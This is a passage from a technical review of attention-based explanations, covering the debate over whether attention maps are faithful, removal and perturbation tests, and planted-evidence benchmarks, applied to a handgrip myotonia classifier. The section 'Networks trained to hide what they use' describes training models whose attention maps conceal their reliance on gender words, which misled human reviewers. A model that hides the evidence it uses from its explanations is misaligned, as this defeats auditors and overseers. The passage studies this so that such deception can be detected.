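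The correlations were much higher, from 0.48 to 0.84, in a simpler network whose activations each depend on a single word. Jain and Wallace suspect that the LSTM's correlations are lower because its states mix in other words. They are probably right, but part of the difference comes from how the gradient is calculated. With the attention weights held fixed, each word's gradient in the simpler network contains that word's attention weight as a factor, so the two rankings are bound to be related. HA-TCN falls between these designs, since each of its activations depends on up to 148 readings.

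To test whether different weights would change the output, Jain and Wallace first shuffled the weights among the words of each text 100 times and recorded the median change. Many predictions barely changed, including some where one word had held much of the attention. For one negative film review, the median change was 0.006.

Jain and Wallace then searched for *adversarial* weights, which differ as much as possible from the originals but keep the predicted probability within 0.01 of its original value. They measured the difference with the Jensen–Shannon divergence, which runs from 0 for identical weights to 0.69 for weights with no overlap. For many texts, the search found weights with a divergence close to the maximum. In the hostile review, it moved the attention from "waste" to "was", and the probability that the review was positive stayed at 0.01. Jain and Wallace argue that the two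 words cannot both be responsible for the prediction.

Texts that the network classed as diabetes-positive were an exception. Shuffling the weights changed these predictions considerably, and the search found only weights fairly close to the originals. Jain and Wallace suspect that a few words indicate diabetes so reliably that the prediction fails without attention to them.

### Hundreds of weights, one score

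The three-position handgrip example shows why alternative weights are easy to find. Its class scores were 0 for the squeeze, +2 for the hold and −1 for the release.

| Squeeze | Hold | Release | Total score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | 0.4 |
| 0.80 | 0.20 | 0 | 0.4 |
| 0 | 0.47 | 0.53 | 0.4 |

Every row gives the same probability of 0.60 that the subject is a patient, yet the release gets no attention in one row and over half of it in another. The weights have to satisfy only two equations, one requiring them to sum to one and the other requiring a total score of 0.4. This leaves one direction in which the weights can move without changing the output when there are three positions, and 748 when there are 750, although no weight may become negative.

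The class scores determine how far the attention weights can move without changing the prediction much. Suppose a discharge summary contains one word with a class score of 10, and every other word scores −2. To predict diabetes with a probability of 0.95, the network must give that word 41 per cent of the attention, and to stay within 0.01 of that probability, it must keep the weight between 40 and 43 per cent. If the word is missing, every word scores −2 and any weights give a probability of 0.12. This would produce the asymmetry between positive and negative cases that Jain and Wallace found.

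Tutek and Šnajder checked the class scores by calculating what an LSTM would predict if all its attention were on one word. The average probability over words was 0.89 for news articles from AG News and 0.71 for short film reviews from the Stanford Sentiment Treebank (SST), so a typical word's state alone already made the final answer likely. When they penalised the distance between each state and its own word, the SST figure fell to 0.59. The weights mattered more once the states were less alike, and shuffling them lowered the F1 score by 18.0 points instead of 5.0.

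Changing the attention weights should affect HA-TCN's decisions more than those of the bidirectional LSTM that Lin and colleagues tested. HA-TCN's activations during the squeeze contain no information about the later release, whereas any state in that LSTM can. If HA-TCN bases its diagnosis on the release, moving its attention to the squeeze should weaken the diagnosis.

### A reply, and four more tests

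Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, found the correlation results convincing but rejected the argument from alternative weights for two reasons. First, the network computes attention weights from its activations, and training adjusts all its parts together, so the weights are not independent parts that one can swap freely. Jain and Wallace picked new weights separately for each text without showing that any network would compute them. Second, they argue that attention offers *an* explanation, not the only one, so finding another does not make it false.

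They proposed four tests: keeping the weights uniform during training, retraining from different random seeds, giving the weights to a simpler model, and training a whole network to attend elsewhere. The table shows the F1 scores from three of these. The simpler model scores each word without seeing its neighbours, then averages the scores using the weights it is given.

| Network and source of its weights | Diabetes | Anaemia | SST | IMDb |
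|---|---|---|---|---|
| LSTM, ordinary attention | 0.775 | 0.938 | 0.831 | 0.902 |
| LSTM, uniform weights | 0.706 | 0.899 | 0.822 | 0.879 |
| LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.690 | 0.938 | 0.815 | 0.905 |
| Simple model, uniform weights | 0.404 | 0.873 | 0.812 | 0.863 |
| Simple model, its own learned weights | 0.699 | 0.920 | 0.817 | 0.888 |
| Simple model, ordinary LSTM's weights | 0.753 | 0.931 | 0.824 | 0.905 |
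| Simple model, weights of the LSTM trained to attend elsewhere | 0.503 | 0.932 | 0.592 | 0.700 |

With uniform attention weights, the LSTM's F1 fell by 0.069 on diabetes, but only from 0.964 to 0.960 on AG News and from 0.942 to 0.934 on 20 Newsgroups. Wiegreffe and Pinter excluded both news datasets from the debate because "attention is not explanation if you don't need it".

This conclusion seems too quick, since a network may use something it could have done without. The IMDb LSTM lost only 2.3 points when Wiegreffe and Pinter trained it with uniform attention weights. When Tutek and Šnajder trained a similar LSTM normally and then made its weights uniform, it lost 10.0 points. *Attention Interpretability Across NLP Tasks* (2019) also reports that altering the weights only after training reduces performance more than using altered weights throughout. Retraining therefore shows whether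 the task requires learned attention, while altering the attention weights of a trained network shows whether that network depends on them.

For the seed test, Wiegreffe and Pinter trained eight LSTMs that differed only in their random starting weights. Attention was quite similar across them on SST, but on diabetes-negative summaries it varied so much that the adversarial weights there look less remarkable. Madhyastha and Jain (2019), in *On Model Stability as a Function of Random Seed*, compared ten seeds and found that on average 40 to 60 per cent of the most important words changed from one network to another. *SEAT* (2022) also found attention unstable across seeds. However, Madhyastha and Jain saw similar variation in gradients and in LIME, a method that fits a simple model around one prediction, so the instability is not unique to attention. It also doesn't prove that attention is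 unfaithful, because two networks trained from different seeds may really rely on different words.

The simple model did better with the LSTM's weights than with weights it learned itself. Wiegreffe and Pinter take this as evidence that the weights are not arbitrary, and it is good evidence. But it shows that the weights mark words that are informative to another model, which is a fact about the data as much as about the LSTM. The adversary's weights may have failed to help the simple model for a similarly indirect reason. An LSTM that puts its weight on "was" can still get information about "waste" from the same state, but the simple model cannot.

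The last test responds most directly to Jain and Wallace. Wiegreffe and Pinter trained a second LSTM to reproduce the first one's predictions while keeping its attention as different as possible. On IMDb, the second LSTM reached a divergence of 0.62, near the maximum, with no loss of F1. On diabetes, it could reach 0.41 without loss, but at 0.65 its F1 fell below that of the LSTM with uniform weights. So for some tasks, whole networks with misleadingly different attention exist. Wiegreffe and Pinter accept this, but add that Jain and Wallace's text-by-text search greatly exaggerated how freely the weights can vary without changing the predictions.

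Tutek and Šnajder see two problems with this test. The second network copies the first one's mistakes as well as its correct answers, so it may be pushed towards the same patterns in the data. A large divergence also does not show whether the new attention falls on irrelevant words or on other words that are just as relevant.

### Networks trained to hide what they use

Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues (2019), in *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations*, asked whether a developer could deliberately produce a reassuring map. They chose a set of forbidden words for each task and added a penalty to the training objective,

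$$-\lambda\log\Big(1-\sum_{t\,\in\,\text{forbidden}}\alpha_t\Big),$$

where $\lambda$ sets its strength. The penalty is zero when the forbidden words get no attention and grows without limit as they take all of it.

One task was to tell surgeons from other physicians using short biographies. The researchers made gender a strong cue by removing most of the female surgeons and male non-surgeons. An ordinary bidirectional LSTM put 50.3 per cent of its attention on gender words and was 96.4 per cent accurate. With the penalty, attention to those words fell to 0.08 per cent and accuracy did not change. Without gender words in the data, accuracy was only 93.3 per cent, so the penalised network must still have been using them.

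It could do this because an LSTM carries information from one word's state to the next. In a related task, where pronouns alone determined the label, the researchers set the attention on pronouns to exactly zero after training, and the LSTM still got over 99 per cent right. A network without recurrent connections fell to about 50 per cent in the same test. It had instead learned much larger vectors for the forbidden words, which offset their tiny weights.

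Pruthi and colleagues then showed the highlighted biographies to three graduate students. The students judged that gender had influenced 66 per cent of the predictions when they saw the ordinary attention maps, and none when they saw the manipulated ones. They rated the manipulated maps 2.67 out of 4 for trustworthiness, close to the 3.00 they gave the ordinary maps. Three students are a very small sample, but the accuracy figures alone establish that the manipulated maps were misleading.

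Attention maps can also be misleading when nobody intends to deceive. Pandey, Vashisht and Ramaswamy (2022), in *On the Interpretability of Attention Networks*, built artificial tasks in which exactly one of nine segments determines the class, so the right segment is known. Some of their networks reached 100 per cent accuracy but gave the most attention to the right segment in only about 70 per cent of cases. One such network scored all the relevant segments of one class as background. It still recognised the class because the resulting average fell in a region separate from those of the other classes. On a harder task built from photographs, ordinary softmax attention gave 95.0 per cent accuracy and found the right segment 79.8 per cent of the time. Sparsemax, which can set weights to exactly zero, found it 91.4 per cent of the time with about the same accuracy. Accuracy on the training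 task is thus a poor guide to which of several possible maps a network will learn.

### How far the two premises hold

The agreement premise is too strong if it means taking gradients or leave-one-out as the truth. Leave-one-out can miss repeated evidence. If a summary mentions diabetes six times, deleting one mention may change nothing, so all six appear unimportant. Jain and Wallace accept that neither measure is a gold standard. They also concede that τ may be low because of noise among hundreds of irrelevant words, even if the rankings agree on the few that matter.

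Still, the low correlations count against the claim researchers make when they draw attention maps, that weights are proportional to relevance. If they were, as Lin and colleagues assume, attention should rank words at least roughly as other sensible measures do, but those measures agree with each other better than with attention. We would also expect weak agreement from the formula for contributions, since an attention weight leaves out the class score.

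Whether the change premise is right depends on what the map is supposed to explain. The claim "The network averaged its activations with these weights, and the average gave this score" is true regardless of what other weights would have done. The claim "The network returned 'patient' because it attended to the release and not the squeeze" is false if attention to the squeeze would have led to the same answer. Jain and Wallace's test is appropriate for this second claim, which a doctor would naturally infer from a highlighted release. Wiegreffe and Pinter are right that failing the test does not make the first claim false.

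Different weights can also give the same output for the harmless reason that the evidence is redundant. *On Explaining with Attention Matrices* (Naim and Asher, 2024) gives the example of a film review with several favourable passages, any one of which would be enough for a favourable classification.

For a clinician, the existence of other weights matters when the alternative maps would call for different actions. It makes no difference which of six mentions of diabetes a program highlights. But suppose that a rough hold and a slow release are each enough for HA-TCN to return "patient". A map that shows only the release hides the fact that the hold would have been sufficient. The doctor needs to know this, because a rough hold may come from a faulty sensor, and a repeat test with a better one might then settle the matter. (The reverse can happen too. *Interpreting Recurrent and Attention-Based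 Neural Models* (2018) shows three nearly identical attention maps from a network that gave three different answers, all correct.)

### When the output does fix the weights

Attention weights are *identifiable* if only one set of weights could have produced a given output. Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) later proved, in *On Identifiability in Transformers*, that attention weights are generally not identifiable when the number of positions in a sequence exceeds the number of entries in each averaged vector by more than one. The proof counts free directions, as in the three-position example, but requires the whole averaged vector to stay the same and not just one score. Softmax weights are always positive, so a small enough step in a free direction leaves them all valid. Lin and colleagues do not give the number of filters in HA-TCN. If it were 64, a layer's weights could move in at least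 750 − 64 − 1 = 685 independent directions without changing its pooled vector or anything after it.

The result does not guarantee unique explanations for short sequences. SST sentences average 19 words and the LSTM states have at least 128 entries, so the averaged vector probably determines the weights. But the final layer reduces this vector to a single score, and many vectors give the same score. This is why Jain and Wallace could find alternative weights for short texts as well.

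Brunner and colleagues suggest subtracting the part of the weights that has no effect on the output and calling the rest *effective attention*. In the language model BERT, this correction removed a large peak in the middle layers' attention to the marker that separates sentences. Naim and Asher modify the method so that the corrected weights still sum to one. Their correction gives every row of the three-position table the same weights (0.33, 0.36 and 0.31).

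Those weights are unique mainly because the method always selects the most even weighting that gives the same output. The network may have computed something quite different, and the doctor can no longer see where it attended. The corrected weights can also be negative, although Naim and Asher say they cannot. If the weights are 0.98, 0.01 and 0.01 and the values are 0, 2 and 1, the correction gives the second position a weight of −0.15.

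It is better to limit the alternatives to weights that the network itself could produce. *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* (2021) defines weights as unidentifiable only if the attention unit could have computed the alternative weights. In HA-TCN, this rules out any set of weights whose largest is more than 7.4 times its smallest, including nearly everything that an unrestricted search would find.

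The network must also use the same formula on every input, which can limit the other weights that would give the same outputs. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, in one kind of attention layer, units with different scoring matrices cannot cancel each other out, so the outputs over all possible inputs determine the distinct units. HA-TCN is not a layer of this kind, but it is also constrained. It must compute all the weights in a layer from one trained vector with a single entry per filter, whereas an adversarial search can choose 750 new weights for every recording. This is consistent with Wiegreffe and Pinter's results, because their adversary also changed the rest of the network and matched the original predictions only approximately.

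### The same tests on the handgrip network

The seed test would be easiest to run on HA-TCN. Lin and colleagues trained it five times on each fold, so every recording was in the test set of five networks. If they kept the trained parameters, they could draw five maps for each of the 737 recordings without training anything new. If the maps differed while the diagnosis stayed the same, they would depend on the training run, and a hospital that retrained its network could expect different ones. If all five usually peaked at the release, that would be only mildly encouraging, since even untrained copies might often peak there.

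Training HA-TCN with uniform weights would take another 50 runs of a small network. With so few subjects, only a drop of several points in accuracy would clearly show that the task needs learned attention. Even without a drop, the ordinary HA-TCN might depend on its weights, as the IMDb results show. The weights in the trained network would therefore need altering too.

Shuffling the attention weights is a poor way to test whether different weights would have given the same decision on a signal. It scatters the large weights over the whole recording, and since neighbouring activations are alike, the result is close to a plain average. Shifting the whole curve of weights back in time, so that its peak moves from the release to the squeeze, would be more informative. If "patient" then often became "healthy", the attention to the release would have affected those diagnoses. If the output hardly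 changed, either the evidence is redundant or the weights were almost equal to begin with.

The tanh makes almost equal weights a real possibility. Suppose the attention scores of the top tenth of steps are 0.1 higher than the rest. The top tenth then holds 10.9 per cent of the weight instead of 10. Moving this advantage from the release to the squeeze changes the total score by about 0.03, even if the average class scores of the two parts differ by 3. The probability changes by less than 0.01, which is within Jain and Wallace's tolerance, yet the red highlight moves to a different part of the curve. The divergence can also be small when the weightings are opposite. If one gives half the steps the maximum score and the other half the minimum, and the other weighting reverses this, their divergence is only 0.33. An adversarial search on HA-TCN should therefore report where the highlight lands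 as well as the divergence.

The guided simple model also needs adapting, so that it scores the 148-step window behind each second-layer activation. A model that scored force readings one at a time would fail with any weights, because the same force occurs during both the squeeze and the release. If HA-TCN's weights then worked better than uniform ones in the adapted model, this would show that they mark informative windows, though not necessarily the ones HA-TCN relies on.

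The most demanding test would be to train another HA-TCN with Pruthi and colleagues' penalty on attention to the release. For a release that lasts 100 steps, the penalty has to cover 247 positions in the second layer, because activations up to 147 steps later can also depend on it. The tanh keeps the combined weight of these positions above about 6 per cent, compared with 33 per cent under uniform weights. The network could offset the lower weight by making the class scores there about five times as large, and a map of the top tenth would not show this. If such a network stayed 94 per cent accurate but lost accuracy when the release was missing from its training data, its map would omit evidence it used. A hospital could not then rely on a map to audit a network from an outside developer. If accuracy instead fell as soon as the penalty moved attention off the release, HA-TCN would be less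 able to use the release without the map showing it, and the original highlight would deserve more trust.

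## What happens when the highlighted part is removed

A doctor who sees the release of the grip highlighted will want to know whether the network would still have returned "patient" without that part of the curve. Researchers test this by removing the parts of the signal that a map ranks highest and measuring how much the output changes. The result depends on what they remove and what they put in its place.

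### Removing a weight or removing the readings

A researcher can work inside the network, setting the attention weight of a position to zero and scaling up the other weights until they sum to one again, which is called renormalising. Alternatively, the researcher can change the force readings themselves and run the whole network again.

Removing a weight tests whether the decision depended on the activation at that position. If the position has weight $\alpha$ and class score $s$, and the total score is $S$ (with $b=0$), the new total is

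$$\frac{S-\alpha s}{1-\alpha}.$$

In the earlier three-position example, the class scores were 0 for the squeeze, +2 for the hold and −1 for the release.

| Position removed | Its attention weight | New total score | Probability of "patient" |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | | 0.40 | 0.60 |
| Squeeze | 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.69 |
| Hold | 0.3 | −0.29 | 0.43 |
| Release | 0.2 | 0.75 | 0.68 |

Only the removal of the hold changes the diagnosis, although the squeeze has more attention.

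Changing the readings has wider effects than zeroing attention weights. In HA-TCN, the reading at step 350 influences the second-layer activations at positions 350 to 497. Zeroing the weights at positions 400 to 474 leaves 73 of those 148 activations in the average. Changing the reading alters all 148, as well as the attention weights, which the network computes from the activations.

The handgrip highlight covers readings, so only the second kind of removal tests it directly. The first kind tests the ranking of positions before the frequency count converts that ranking into a highlight. If the ranking passes its test and the highlight fails, the conversion is a likely cause.

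### Serrano and Smith's experiments

Serrano and Smith (2019), in *Is Attention Interpretable?*, removed attention weights from trained text classifiers. They started from the hierarchical attention network, which applies attention to the words in each sentence and then to the sentences. Lin and colleagues describe this network as a forerunner of HA-TCN. Serrano and Smith also built flat versions with a single attention step over all the words. They trained every version on four datasets, one of questions sorted into ten topics and three of reviews sorted by rating, and removed weights only from the last attention step.

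Serrano and Smith first removed one attention weight at a time. In the hierarchical network with a recurrent encoder (the layers that compute each activation from a word and its context), removing the weight of the most attended sentence changed the decision in 9 to 14 per cent of texts, depending on the dataset, compared with about 2 to 5 per cent for a random sentence. Attention was therefore informative, but in most texts the decision stayed the same without the top sentence. They suggest that the evidence is often spread over several sentences, any of which would be enough.

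They then removed weights one at a time from the top of a ranking until the decision changed. A good ranking should need few removals. They compared four rankings: random order, attention weight, the gradient of the winning class's probability with respect to each attention weight, and the product of weight and gradient. In the three-position example, the squeeze is first in the attention ranking, and it takes two removals to change the diagnosis. The gradient ranking follows the class scores, so the hold is removed first and one removal is enough.

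The gradient ranking usually changed the decision with fewer removals than the attention ranking on real texts too. In each of the 16 networks with an encoder, it needed fewer removals on at least 1.6 times as many texts as attention did. The product was often slightly better still. Attention usually beat random order, so Serrano and Smith call it a noisy predictor of importance. None of the rankings is guaranteed to find the smallest set of removals, but if another ranking needs fewer removals than attention, then attention did not find the smallest set.

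The encoder strongly affected how many words had to be removed before the decision changed. Flat networks with recurrent encoders often required removing a large share of the words, even though most of the attention was on a few of them. Far fewer removals were needed with convolutional encoders, which let each activation draw only on a word and its two neighbours on either side. Fewer still were needed without an encoder, and attention then did about as well as the gradient, or better. A recurrent encoder probably copies the evidence into many activations, so much of it remains after a few are removed.

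### What to expect from HA-TCN

HA-TCN has a wide convolutional encoder. Five words are 4 per cent of an average Yelp review in Serrano and Smith's data, whereas a field of 50 steps is 7 per cent of a handgrip recording and one of 148 steps is 20 per cent. In the hierarchical text networks, where five neighbouring sentences can be most of a review, convolutions did much less to reduce the number of removals needed to change a decision. HA-TCN's first layer should therefore behave rather like the flat convolutional networks, while its second layer should need more removals.

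HA-TCN caps its attention weights, unlike Serrano and Smith's networks, so the top tenth of positions can hold at most 45 per cent of a layer's weight. This makes the diagnosis less likely to change early as positions are removed. Suppose a recording has a patient score of 2, which gives a probability of 0.88, and the average class score of the top tenth is 3 points higher than that of the rest. If the top tenth holds 23 per cent of the weight, removing it lowers the score by 0.23 × 3 = 0.69 and the probability to 0.79. At the 45 per cent limit, the probability falls to 0.66. These figures ignore the ReLU steps and the other layer. The diagnosis could therefore stay the same after the removal of every position that produces the highlight, even when those positions favour it.

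I would not apply the figure of 1.6 to handgrip data, because Serrano and Smith tested only text classification tasks with at least five classes. But in their tests, attention matched the gradient only in networks without an encoder. HA-TCN has an encoder, so their result shifts the burden of proof to anyone who claims that its attention weights explain its classifications.

### Curves and scores for removal

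Most removal tests on time series change the readings. *Class-Dependent Perturbation Effects in Evaluating Time Series Attributions* (Baer, Grau and colleagues, 2025) describes the standard procedure. A program replaces the time steps a few at a time, from the highest score on the map to the lowest, and records the probability of the original class after each replacement. The resulting *deletion curve* should fall quickly if the map is good. The program then repeats the procedure from the lowest score to the highest, and this second curve should stay high.

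Suppose a map divides a recording into four parts and ranks them in the order release, hold, squeeze and rest. Assume for now that a neutral replacement exists for any part that is removed.

| Parts replaced | Probability of "patient", highest-ranked first | Probability of "patient", lowest-ranked first |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 1 | 0.40 | 0.88 |
| 2 | 0.30 | 0.85 |
| 3 | 0.25 | 0.70 |
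| 4 | 0.20 | 0.20 |

The *degradation score* is the gap between the two curves, averaged over all the replacements. Here the gaps are 0.48, 0.55, 0.45 and 0, so the score is 0.37. A random ranking would score about zero, and a negative score means the lowest-ranked parts mattered more.

An *insertion curve* starts with everything replaced and restores the highest-ranked parts first. In this example, its values are 0.20, 0.70, 0.85, 0.88 and 0.90, which is the right-hand column read from bottom to top.

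*Comprehensiveness* and *sufficiency* are each a single comparison from these curves. Comprehensiveness is the fall in probability when the top-ranked part is removed, here 0.90 − 0.40 = 0.50. Sufficiency is the fall when only that part is kept, here 0.90 − 0.70 = 0.20. A good explanation has high comprehensiveness and, despite the name, a low sufficiency value. Calculating both helps to detect redundant evidence. If a rough hold and a slow release were each enough for the diagnosis, removing the release or keeping only the release would hardly change the output, so both values would be near zero.

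A mean fall of 0.3 over many recordings could come from a fall of 0.3 in every recording, or from a fall of 0.6 in half of them and none in the others. *Revisiting the robustness of post-hoc interpretability methods* (2024) therefore examines the spread of the falls as well as the mean.

A good deletion curve also doesn't prove that a ranking explains the decision. In *Predictive Surprise as Self-Grounding Concept Bottleneck for Interpretable Time Series*, Abeywickrama, Eldele and colleagues (2026) divided smartphone recordings of everyday activities into segments and deleted them in ranked order. GradientSHAP, an explanation method that uses the classifier's gradients, gave an area under the accuracy curve of 0.411, where lower is better. Ranking the segments by how closely each resembled patterns learned without labels gave 0.418. This second ranking ignores which class the classifier chose,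 so it may have scored almost as well simply because deleting typical segments lowers accuracy a lot.

### A cut recording can look healthy

The main objection to removing readings is that the altered signal may be unlike anything in the training data. *Towards A Unified Information Bottleneck Framework for Time Series Explanations* (2026) calls this a critical flaw, because the classifier's response to such a signal is unreliable. The problem is worse on handgrip data, because removing some readings creates misleading evidence about the disease.

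Suppose a patient's rescaled force stays at 1 until step 330 and then falls in a straight line to zero over 250 steps. If we set the entire release to zero, the force drops from 1 to 0 in a single step. An instant release is the clearest possible sign of a healthy hand, so the network would probably switch from "patient" to "healthy", and the map would pass the test. But the test would have replaced evidence of disease with evidence of health instead of removing the evidence about relaxation.

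The same cut would barely change a healthy recording, because a fast release would only become slightly faster. The attention map would then seem wrong, even if the network had relied on the release as much as it did in a patient's recording. Filling the gap with the recording's mean force would reverse the pattern. The hand would seem to keep gripping at, say, 40 per cent of its maximum for 250 steps, so the network might reclassify a healthy recording as "patient" but still classify a patient's recording correctly.

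Removing only the published kind of highlight is no better. If the highlight covers steps 327 to 401 of this patient's recording, zeroing it makes the force drop to nothing and then jump back to about 0.7 at step 402, with most of the slow release still to come. Zeroing other parts of the signal also creates false events. For example, zeroing 75 steps of the hold looks like a sudden release followed by a second squeeze. If the classifier responded strongly to this, the hold would seem important.

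Baer and colleagues found this one-sidedness on real data when they tested two networks and five explanation methods on four public datasets. One method, occlusion, scores each time step by how much the output changes when that step is blanked out. For one network on the FordA engine recordings, occlusion maps had a mean degradation score of 0.205 when readings were replaced with zero. Subtracting half the gap between the two classes' scores left −0.001, so the scores must have been about 0.41 for one class and zero for the other. Baer and colleagues suspect that the networks had learned to associate certain replacement values with a particular class.

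Whether a map passes the test can even depend on what replaces the removed readings. On Wafer, a set of sensor recordings from chip manufacture, the same occlusion maps for the same network scored 0.329 when a local average replaced the readings and −0.164 when random noise did.

### Choosing a replacement

Höllig, Thoma and Grimm (2023) point out in *XTSC-Bench* that black or white pixels can blank out part of an image, but that zeros and class means may carry information in a time series. Three other replacements are worth considering for a handgrip release.

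Averaging many recordings step by step produces a curve that blurs events that happen at different times. If healthy people let go instantly at moments spread evenly over 100 steps, their average curve falls gradually over those 100 steps. Its RT90-5 is 85 steps, even though every release took one step. The average of healthy hands could therefore look myotonic. Aligning the recordings at the start of the release would reduce the blur, but someone would still have to decide how many patients to include in the average.

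**Interpolation** replaces the removed part with a straight line from the last reading before the gap to the first one after it, which avoids sudden jumps. This works well in the middle of the hold, where the force is steady and already close to a straight line. It fails across the release because it removes only the shape of the fall, such as the long tail at the end, and keeps the duration. A line over 250 steps has an RT90-5 of about 212 steps, so the recording still looks like a patient's.

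A researcher could replace the release in a patient's recording with a healthy person's, scaled to start at the patient's force, and fill any remaining steps with baseline readings. Each part of the result would come from a real hand. The replacement need not be neutral, because the test is whether the diagnosis changes with the release. Splicing may itself affect the network's output, so each recording also needs a control in which the new release comes from another patient. If the healthy release changes the diagnosis in 70 per cent of patients and the other patient's release changes it in 10 per cent, most of the effect comes from how fast the hand lets go.

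This third option seems the best for HA-TCN, but few donors are available. They should be people the network has not trained on, and each test group of five or six subjects contains only about two healthy people. A combination such as a weak, rough hold followed by a fast release may also be rare in practice. Swapping squeezes and holds in the same way would show whether the network reacts to any unusual combination or to the release in particular.

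The network could also be trained on cut signals from the start. In *Evaluation of post-hoc interpretability methods in time-series classification*, Turbé and colleagues (2023) aimed to avoid both the shift in the data and retraining after each removal. According to Baer and colleagues, Turbé's group included altered signals in the original training. Cuts should then no longer cause erratic output, because the training data contained similar signals. But an HA-TCN trained on cut curves might rely on different evidence from the published one, so the test results might not apply to the published network.

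### Retraining after the cut

Hooker, Erhan and colleagues proposed a different remedy in *A Benchmark for Interpretability Methods in Deep Neural Networks* (2019). They removed the pixels ranked most important from every training and test image, trained a new network on the altered images and measured its accuracy. Because the new network has seen such images throughout training, a fall in accuracy should reflect lost information. Several popular gradient-based methods did no better than choosing pixels at random.

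The objection to retraining is that it tests a new network, not the one the map was meant to explain. Suppose HA-TCN uses only the release, but a rough hold is equally informative. With the release removed, a new network can learn to use the hold and be just as accurate. The map would then fail the test even though it correctly showed what HA-TCN uses. Retraining measures whether the highlighted part contains information found nowhere else in the recordings, rather than whether HA-TCN relies on that part.

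The position of the blanked-out segment can also reveal the class. For example, the one-directional LSTM's average attention peaked about 90 steps later in patients than in healthy subjects. If a researcher blanked out those peaks, a new network could distinguish patients from healthy subjects by the position of the blank. Accuracy would then stay high for a reason unrelated to grip force. HA-TCN's attention peaks at the same position in both groups, so the blank should reveal less about the class there.

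In *AnchorMoE*, Xie, Tan and colleagues (2026) did the reverse, keeping only the top 20 per cent of time steps and retraining a classifier on them. On a set of recorded pen movements, accuracy was 77.1 per cent with a random 20 per cent of steps and 93.8 per cent with the steps chosen by their own method. On a set of gesture recordings, steps chosen by plain gradients gave 56.3 per cent, below the 62.4 per cent from random steps.

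Random steps do well because they are scattered. A fifth of a handgrip recording is 150 steps, and 150 points spread over the curve would trace its whole shape, including the speed of the release. A fair comparison for a compact highlight is a compact block of the same length at a random position. Each comparison would again take 50 training runs per version.

### Randomising the parameters

Another test changes the network instead of the signal. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2018), Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues replaced trained parameters with random ones, starting with the final layer and working back towards the input. Some maps failed because they hardly changed, including those from guided backpropagation, a variant of the gradient that discards negative values during the backward pass. Those maps mostly traced the edges in the image. Plain gradients passed. In a second test,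 the researchers compared maps from networks trained on shuffled labels with maps from networks trained on the correct labels.

Attention maps necessarily fail the first step of this test, which randomises the final layer. HA-TCN computes its attention weights before that layer, so the diagnoses become meaningless but the weights and highlights don't change. A contribution map would change, because class scores depend on the final layer. The attention map can still be an accurate record of where the network attended.

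Randomising the earlier layers is more informative because it lets researchers compare the trained network's maps with those of untrained copies. Training on shuffled diagnoses would add a finer comparison, with networks that were trained but learned nothing about myotonia. With only 55 subjects, a few shufflings would match the true diagnoses fairly well by chance, so the test should use several.

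A map that changes when the model's parameters are randomised meets only a minimum requirement. It depends on the parameters in some way, but it could still highlight the wrong part of the curve.

### Series with planted evidence

Researchers can check whether a map points to the right part of a signal by creating data in which they know that part. They generate background signals, plant a pattern that determines the class, and record where they put it. *xaitimesynth* (2026) describes a Python package for building such data.

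Ismail and colleagues built a large set of such tests in *Benchmarking Deep Learning Interpretability in Time Series Predictions* (2020). They compared methods on recurrent networks, TCNs and transformers, measuring precision (how much of the highlighted signal was informative) and recall (how much of the informative signal was highlighted). The methods generally failed to identify important features reliably over time. Ismail and colleagues attribute this mainly to confusion between time steps and channels in recordings with several measurements per step. Scoring the time steps first and the channels second improved the maps substantially.

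A handgrip recording has only one channel, so that problem does not arise. Höllig and colleagues generated 60 single-channel and 60 multi-channel datasets in the same way, and the maps located the planted evidence better in the single-channel ones. Even there, no method was best on every measure. The highest-ranked time steps often fell within the planted evidence, but much of the total importance was assigned to steps outside it.

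Data with planted patterns can also show whether removal tests reward correct maps. Baer, Grau and colleagues (2025), in *Why Do Class-Dependent Evaluation Effects Occur with Time Series Feature Attributions?*, planted one pattern in each noisy 150-step series. In some datasets the pattern was stronger in class 1 than in class 0, and in others it was longer. The maps matched the planted positions better for class 1 in seven of the eight datasets, but they scored better on the removal test for class 0 in six of the eight. Within each dataset and class, the rank correlation between the two measures ranged from −0.18 to 0.29, so a map that scored well on one measure often scored poorly on the other.

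This matters for myotonia because a patient's release is a longer version of a healthy one, much like the patterns in half of these datasets. A study of HA-TCN should therefore report removal scores for patients and healthy subjects separately. However, the low correlations could have a cause other than a flaw in removal. Baer and colleagues counted the whole pattern as the right answer, but a network may need only part of it, such as the moment when a raised level begins. A faithful map would then highlight only those few steps and score poorly for missing the rest.

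The newer datasets of Xie and colleagues add decoys to some series, in the form of conspicuous motifs unrelated to the class. Each series has 128 steps in four channels and belongs to one of three classes, determined by one or two short motifs. The table shows how well four methods ranked the true segments, with 1 being a perfect score. Integrated gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank input to the real one, and FIT estimates how much each new observation shifts the prediction. AnchorMoE adds up one contribution per segment to make its prediction, and its map shows those contributions.

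| Method | One motif and a faint background cue | Two motifs and one decoy |
|---|---|---|
| Random ranking | 0.199 | 0.392 |
| Plain gradient | 0.148 | 0.512 |
| Integrated gradients | 0.256 | 0.734 |
| FIT | 0.353 | 0.578 |
| AnchorMoE | 0.584 | 0.799 |

FIT beats integrated gradients in the first column but loses to it in the second, so the order of the methods depends on the dataset. The first column is also hard to interpret. Its faint background cue is a small shift in one channel that differs between classes, but Xie and colleagues did not mark it as evidence. A network could use the shift to tell the classes apart, and a map that accurately showed this would lose points. A planted pattern is certain to be what the network used only if nothing else in the signal distinguishes the classes.

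### A planted test for handgrip curves

Lin and colleagues' 270 healthy recordings would make a good background because they contain real squeezes, holds and releases. A researcher could add a small ripple to the hold in half of each person's recordings and train a new HA-TCN to detect it. Each person would contribute equally to both classes, so recognising a person's hand would not help the network. The researcher should add the ripple after rescaling the force to between 0 and 1. If a ripple added earlier raised the peak, rescaling would shrink the rest of the curve and give the network a second cue.

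The researcher should also slow the release in half of the recordings of each class, as a decoy. The release would then look myotonic but wouldn't help tell the classes apart. This would expose an attention map that highlights the release anyway, perhaps because the force changes there.

Planting a ripple also solves the problem of what to put in place of the removed part. The researcher removes the ripple by restoring the original recording, which is a natural signal like those in the network's training data. If this changes nearly every "ripple" classification to "no ripple", the network depends on the planted part, and the researcher can score the attention map against it.

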